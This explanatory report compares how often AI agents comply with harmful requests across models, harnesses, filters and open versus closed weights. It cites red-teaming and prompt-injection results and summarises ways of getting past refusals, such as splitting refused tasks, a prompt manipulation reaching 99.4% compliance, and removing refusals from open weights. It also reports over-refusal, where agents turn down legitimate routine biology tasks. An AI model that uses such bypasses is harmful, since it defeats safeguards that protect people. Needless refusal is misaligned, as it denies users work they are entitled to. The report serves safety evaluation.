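### The 2025 red-teaming challenge

Capability might still help an agent recognise attempts to manipulate it. The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan tested this in a public challenge in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, for example by disclosing private records. The agents ran on 22 models and had simulated tools, and the challenge covered 44 forbidden behaviours.

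About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every behaviour at least once. According to Gray Swan (2025), the success rate was lowest against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on (1.47%) and highest against Llama 3.3 70B (6.49%).

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the challenge, reports that more capable models tended to resist attacks somewhat better, but not consistently. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and does better on capability tests, yet attacks on it succeeded slightly more often (2.58% vs. 2.41%). OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but differed substantially in how well they resisted. More reasoning made little difference. It lowered the attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 1.61% to 1.47%, while the rate against o3-mini rose from 4.23% to 4.75% on its high reasoning setting.

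Openness predicted attack success much better than capability did here. Gray Swan named 15 of the 22 models, four of which had public weights at the time. Three of those four, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral's Pixtral Large and Llama 3.1 405B, had the highest attack success rates of all. The fourth, Cohere's Command R, resisted better than o3-mini and Grok-2. Among the 15 named models, openness accounts for 58% of the variance in success rates (7% expected by chance) and the developer for 85% (36% by chance). When the AI Security Institute compared models' resistance with their scores on a science test, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variance.

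This is good evidence that the open-weight models of early 2025 were easier to manipulate, but it does not apply to direct requests. Attacks on Llama 3.1 405B had the third-highest success rate in the challenge, although the model had refused about nine in ten of AgentHarm's direct requests. The challenge also included prompt injection attacks, which were hidden in outside data and succeeded more often than attacks typed into the chat (27.1% against 5.7% in the paper's breakdown).

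A later competition, limited to prompt injection, again showed only a weak link between capability and resistance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also highly capable.

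### How much depends on the request

The same model helps with some kinds of harm far more often than others. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 140 requests for help with serious wrongdoing, 20 in each of seven domains, and repeated each request three times. The models complied with 14.7% of requests about human trafficking but 85.7% of requests to design surveillance systems.

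| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Domain of harm | 36% |
| Scenario within the domain | 26% |
| Model | 15% |
| Particular combinations of model and scenario | 24% |

The 15% that Bugaud attributes to the model is a share of the spread in results for individual requests. The 62% and 96% that the developer accounted for in AgentHarm are shares of the spread in the models' averages, so the figures don't conflict. If every model receives the same requests, an easy or difficult domain moves all the averages together and doesn't change the gaps between them.

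| Model | Trafficking | Surveillance | Average, seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 52% | 16% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27% | 100% | 57% |

Llama's compliance is 47 points higher for surveillance requests than for trafficking requests, and Mistral's is 73 points higher. Mistral complies more often than Llama with both types, by 22 points for trafficking and 48 for surveillance. The type of request therefore predicts a single answer better than the model does. But the 41-point gap between the two models' averages must come from the models, since both received the same 140 requests.

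The scenarios chosen could happen to put a particular model at a disadvantage, which would distort the averages. The last row of Bugaud's breakdown, for combinations of model and scenario, provides a check. Dividing each sum of squares by its number of independent comparisons gives about 28.8 for the model (115.0 / 4) and about 0.33 for combinations of model and scenario (184.7 / 556, where 556 is 4 × 139). The first figure is 87 times the second, so the choice of scenarios accounts for only about 1% of the spread between the five averages.

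Bugaud's data can't show whether the spread in compliance came from the developers or from something else about the models, such as their size. Each model comes from a different company, and the largest model complied least while the smallest complied most.

The share for domain also depends on which domains a tester picks. Bugaud deliberately mixed harms that have dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies in the United States with harms that do not. Compliance in the four domains with such laws ranged only from 14.7% to 25.0%. AgentHarm and Arena use more plainly harmful requests, so the type of request probably matters less there. In Arena's test, compliance differed by 7 points between scams and cyberattacks, and by 41 points between models.

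Even within a domain, compliance can depend heavily on the details of the request. In Bugaud's labour domain, the models complied with none of the requests about exploiting migrants but with 84% of those about monitoring workers. Many of the requests that succeeded described the harm as an engineering problem, although Bugaud did not test the effect of that wording separately.

Bugaud repeated the test on five closed models through GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Average compliance ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1, and compliance was again highest in scientific fraud and surveillance. The closed models averaged about 5% and the open-weight ones 42%. This gap seems to favour the openness hypothesis, but the closed models ran with Copilot's instructions and filters, while the open-weight ones were compressed and ran with no instructions. A coding tool may also refuse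 requests only because they are unrelated to code.

All of these were chat requests, and two language models did the grading without any human check. The shares of variance could be quite different for agents. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, 2026) gave five models the same requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that the models refused in chat, 10 to 52% led to unsafe tool calls once the models had tools. Nobody has published a similar breakdown of variance by domain, scenario and model for agents.

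### The effect of added instructions

Written instructions can change how often a model refuses, without further training. Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse harmful requests and ran AgentHarm again. GPT-4o's harm score fell from 48.4% to 16.6%, but Mistral Large 2's fell only from 82.2% to 69.1%.

The instruction cut GPT-4o's harm score by about two thirds and Mistral's by about one sixth, so the gap between them grew from 34 points to 53. If instructions explained why models differ, giving both models the same one should have narrowed the gap. It probably grew because the instruction mostly activates refusals a model has already learned. In *AgentAlign*, an instruction barely changed the refusal rate of Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B, while training raised it to 80%, which fits this explanation.

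Text unrelated to safety can also change the results. Yildirim placed a short description of the user's ordinary job and hobbies before each AgentHarm task, and in another version added that the user had a mental health condition. DeepSeek 3.2's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 47.7% to 56.8% with the description and to 61.9% with the added sentence. Most other models also refused more harmful tasks, but they generally refused more harmless ones too. Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate on harmless tasks rose from 28% to 46%. With the longer description, harm scores still ranged from 4.4% for Opus to 45.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, so the differences between models remained large.

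### The same model in different software

Changing the whole agent harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools and controls when the model is called, has the largest effects. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, both on their own and inside five harnesses for scientific research. Most requests asked how to make a compound more toxic or otherwise more dangerous. The table shows refusal rates for direct requests, averaged over three runs.

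| Software | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% | 46.0% |
| CACTUS | 82.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 58.0% |
| ChemToolAgent | 84.0% | 72.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Biomni | 78.0% | 83.3% | 74.7% | 57.3% |
| STELLA | 95.3% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| DrugAgent | 18.7% | 39.3% | 25.3% | 8.7% |

All four models are closed and come from one company, so neither openness nor the developer's identity can explain these differences. The software accounts for 65% of the variance in the table and the model for 25%. But without DrugAgent, the software accounts for only 6% and the model for 72%. Most of the harnesses lowered refusals moderately, though three raised them for GPT-6 Luna.

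GPT-5.2 gave harmful help in 1.3% of runs on its own and 50.0% in DrugAgent. Lower refusal rates did not always mean more harm. GPT-6 Luna refused only 8.7% of requests in DrugAgent but gave harmful help in 1.3% of runs. The refusal figures come from a search for key phrases, which can miss unusually worded refusals, and some answers may have been useless.

Changes in compliance with harmful requests do not follow changes in skill either. DrugAgent lowered GPT-5.2's score on 50 GPQA questions from 62% to 28% while making it much more compliant with harmful requests. STELLA raised the score to 76%, but compliance stayed at about 1%.

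Lee and colleagues don't know which part of a harness causes the change. They switched off external tools or memory in STELLA and tools in Biomni, then tested two of the models with attacks that adapted to earlier answers. The attacks succeeded about as often as they did with those features on, and far more often than against the models alone. So tools are unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the harness's instructions or repeated calls to the model may matter more.

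### Which explanation has the best evidence?

The evidence is strongest for software and instructions. Lee and colleagues changed only the harness, keeping the model and requests the same, so the harness must have caused the change in behaviour. Their study covers one company's models and one field of science, but in the browser-agent and tool experiments described earlier, models also refused less when moved to a new setting.

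Type of request comes second. It has a very large effect in chat, and the effect appeared in both open and closed models. The size of the effect for agents is still unknown, and it shrinks when testers choose only plainly criminal requests.

Of these three explanations, capability has the weakest evidence. It clearly affects how much harm an agent does after accepting a harmful request, but it does not reliably predict whether the agent will accept.

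When one model scores worse than another on the same test, capability is the hardest of the three explanations to rule out, because a tester can give every model the same requests and software but not the same skill. Tests that let the software vary are harder to interpret. *AgentAbstain*, one such test, still found a gap between open and closed models after running some of them in different software, but most comparisons of open and closed models don't include this check.

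## When does openness itself change what an agent will do?

Openness affects harmful compliance in two ways, regardless of how the developer trained the model. The provider of a closed model can run filters around it, while people who download an open-weight model can run it without any. People can also remove an open-weight model's refusals after its release, or bypass them in ways that no provider can block. These effects matter more for what a determined user can get an agent to do than for how the agent, as shipped, responds to a direct request.

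### Refusals from the API and refusals from the model

The provider of a closed model controls some of the software around it. An API-layer safeguard can block a request before it reaches the model, or block the model's reply before it reaches the user. A tester may record either block as a refusal, although the model itself never declined the request.

LatchBio's 2026 study, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, counts such blocks separately from the model's own refusals. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, had 14 experts write 107 tasks for AI agents. Sixty-one are routine analyses adapted from published research. The other 46, called red-team tasks, look like real research but hide a biological hazard. LatchBio ran the tasks on 16 combinations of model and agent software.

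In most of these combinations, the API blocked tasks more often than the model refused them. With GPT-5.5, the API blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model refused 4% after reasoning about them.

GPT-5.5 never received the tasks that the API's filter blocked, so without the filter it could have refused anywhere from 4% to 44% of all tasks. It refused 4 of every 60 tasks that reached it, or about 7%. If it refused the blocked tasks at the same rate, removing the filter would cut the share of tasks blocked or refused from 44% to 7%. The true share without the filter is probably higher, since the filter blocks the tasks that look most dangerous. LatchBio also asked agents to judge whether a task should go ahead instead of doing it. In one such set-up, the API again blocked 40% of the routine tasks, but GPT-5.5 itself turned down another 20%, a third of the tasks it received.

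Every refusal of a routine task was a mistake, because those tasks are legitimate. Across the 16 combinations, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused many tasks of one kind also tended to refuse many of the other (r = 0.91). LatchBio concludes that refusals depend mainly on wording. The routine tasks often contain words such as "pathogen", while the experts avoided obvious warning words in the red-team tasks.

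A filter can therefore greatly raise a refusal rate and still miss a well-hidden hazard. It should do better on direct requests, which state the harm openly, but LatchBio's tasks don't include any.

### Filters around open-weight models

A provider can add a filter to an open-weight model too. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, an older chat test, graded two open-weight Mistral models "Fair" on their own and "Good" with a filter on their output.

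Moonshot AI runs a filter around Kimi K3 in its own service, but another company offers the same weights without one. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Ajay Agarwal, 2026) compares the two versions, which is close to the ideal way to measure what a filter adds. However, Agarwal also switched off the model's reasoning in the unfiltered version, so either change could explain a difference in the results. Using the same reasoning setting for both would solve this.

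Few people could run the largest open-weight models at home. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts its model in the class of 3 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, the parameters would need 1.5 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a good home computer has. Most people will therefore use such a model through a company that hosts it, with whatever filters that company runs. But because the weights are public, a user who dislikes those filters can choose another host or rent machines to run the model without them.

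A host's filter could also make an open-weight model look more cautious than it is without the filter. On Weidener and colleagues' leaderboard, Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of biology questions, including 91% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3, which also have public weights, refused 1% or fewer. If a filter caused some of Kimi's refusals, people who downloaded the model and ran it without that filter would see fewer refusals.

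### How the Artificial Analysis Safety Index counts filters

Anyone who compares open and closed models has to decide whether to include filters. In its Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis includes them for closed models but runs open-weight models without any. It also looks at API refusals and model refusals separately, which readers need to tell how much of a closed model's score comes from its training.

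The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so its requests are more plainly harmful than those in many other 2026 tests. Four of its five evaluations are adapted from public benchmarks. Artificial Analysis built the fifth to test whether common tricks can overcome a model's refusals. A model's score is a weighted average of how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with refusals counting for more.

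Artificial Analysis lists malicious tool calls as "future scope", so its index doesn't yet measure whether an agent would carry out a harmful task.

This way of testing can give different results for two models with identical training. Suppose an open-weight model and a closed model would each refuse 70 of 100 harmful requests on their own, but the closed model's provider also runs a filter that blocks 60 of the 100. The difference between their results depends on how many of the blocked requests the closed model would have accepted.

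| Model and filter | Requests the model would accept | Of these, blocked by the filter | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, no filter | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Closed, filter blocks only what the model would refuse | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Closed, filter works independently of the model | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Closed, filter blocks everything the model would accept | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If r is the model's own refusal rate and b is the share of the requests it would accept that the filter blocks, then

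measured compliance = (1 − r) × (1 − b).

In the third row, this is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. Someone who saw only 12% for the closed model and 30% for the open-weight one might conclude that the closed model's developer had trained it better. The filter could also hide worse training. If the closed model refused only 50 requests by itself and the filter still blocked 60% of the rest, its measured compliance would be 20%, lower than the open-weight model's 30%.

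Counting the filter also makes the openness and practice hypotheses harder to separate, because a filter is a safety practice that a developer can enforce only by keeping the weights private.

### What changes after release

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released gpt-oss. The Combating Terrorism Center found that open-weight models altered this way had almost no guardrails left.

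Some manipulations bypass a model's refusals without altering its weights. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested one for FAR.AI in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. When they asked the model directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, it complied with 0.3% of requests. Under a simple manipulation that worked in every area they tested, it complied with up to 99.4%.

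The 0.3% may not apply to all agents built on this model. In Arena's test, where the model had tools and the requests included scams and invasions of privacy, it complied in 8.4% of runs. It was still one of the more cautious open-weight models as shipped, but that caution did not protect it against this manipulation.

A developer who learns of such a weakness can fix the next version but not the copies people already have, as FAR.AI notes in *Security Stress Test*, which covers DeepSeek V4 Pro. People with little skill can reuse a single manipulation for many different requests, and once someone shares it, it keeps working on those copies indefinitely. The provider of a closed model, however, can patch its service for all users at once.

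### How dangerous is a model without refusals?

Removing a model's refusals makes it more likely to carry out harmful requests but not more skilled, so the harm it can do still depends on its abilities. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers trained it to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse, as described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025). The resulting model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. It might have slightly extended what other open-weight models could already do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

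The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds because o3 comes with refusals and its provider's filters, while a misused copy of gpt-oss has neither. The comparison with other open-weight models is more relevant, because a criminal could already have downloaded those. It suggests that gpt-oss added little to the danger in August 2025, but it covers only one model at one time.

Open-weight models have become much more capable since then. CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, on average, in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better, performing about as well as the closed model Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026,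 and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. The institute had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

A developer can also limit what an open-weight model is able to do. Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Such a limit should still hold after someone removes the model's refusals, because the model can't use a skill it lacks. Further training might restore the skill, though, and the institute's results show that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still very capable at hacking. Nobody has published how much better it would have done without the reduction.

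### Behaviour as shipped and behaviour a determined user can obtain

Much of the disagreement about open-weight models comes from confusing two questions. The practice hypothesis is mostly about how an agent, as shipped, responds to a direct harmful request. Many warnings about open weights are about what someone can get the model to do after working hard to bypass its refusals, or after removing them.

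| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| A direct request to the model as shipped | Depends on training and on any filter the host runs | Depends on training and on the provider's filter |
| What a determined user can obtain | Probably most of what the model is able to do | Depends on how well the provider defends it |

The wide spread among open-weight models in Arena's test and the gains from *AgentAlign* training suggest that developers' choices may matter most for how an agent behaves as shipped. A person who gives up after a refusal, or a company whose staff use an agent for ordinary work, will mostly see this behaviour.

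Openness may matter more for what a determined user can obtain. As shipped, Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3.1 Flash were 36 points apart in Arena's test. If a manipulation or an altered copy brought both close to 100% compliance, nearly all of this gap would disappear, along with most of the effect of training, and the models would differ mainly in how competently they carried out the tasks. So far, this is a projection from a few models. FAR.AI's 99.4% is the highest rate it found for Kimi, and the tests asked for harmful help rather than for an agent to complete a harmful task.

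Refusal training still makes misuse of open-weight models somewhat harder, since a user has to find a manipulation that works or obtain an altered copy. But once one person has found a manipulation or altered the model, anyone can copy the result, and no provider can close their account.

### Closed models that are easy to break

Models with private weights can still be easy to misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* shows that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can be broken cheaply. In *SafeArena*, splitting up refused tasks was enough to get around Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models.

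Other closed models are much harder to break. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models in its November 2026 competition, and that only 1,179 of them ever succeeded. If attempts were independent and each had a chance p of working, an attacker would need n of them for an even chance of at least one success, where

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.5.

At the competition's success rates of 0.3% and 11.4% per attempt, an attacker would need about 231 attempts for an even chance of at least one success against the closed GPT-6.1 Terra, and about six against the open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Skilled attackers would need far fewer than average, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the difference in effort. They also understate the advantage of private weights, because someone who downloads Nemotron can modify the model instead of relying on prompts.

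Knowing that a model's weights are public is therefore more useful for predicting what a determined user can obtain than knowing that they are private. If a capable model has public weights, a forecaster can expect determined users to get most of what it can do. If the weights are private, the difficulty of getting past the safeguards varies enormously, and the forecaster has to know which defences the provider runs. Those defences can change from one week to the next, so a closed model that is easy to break today may not stay that way.
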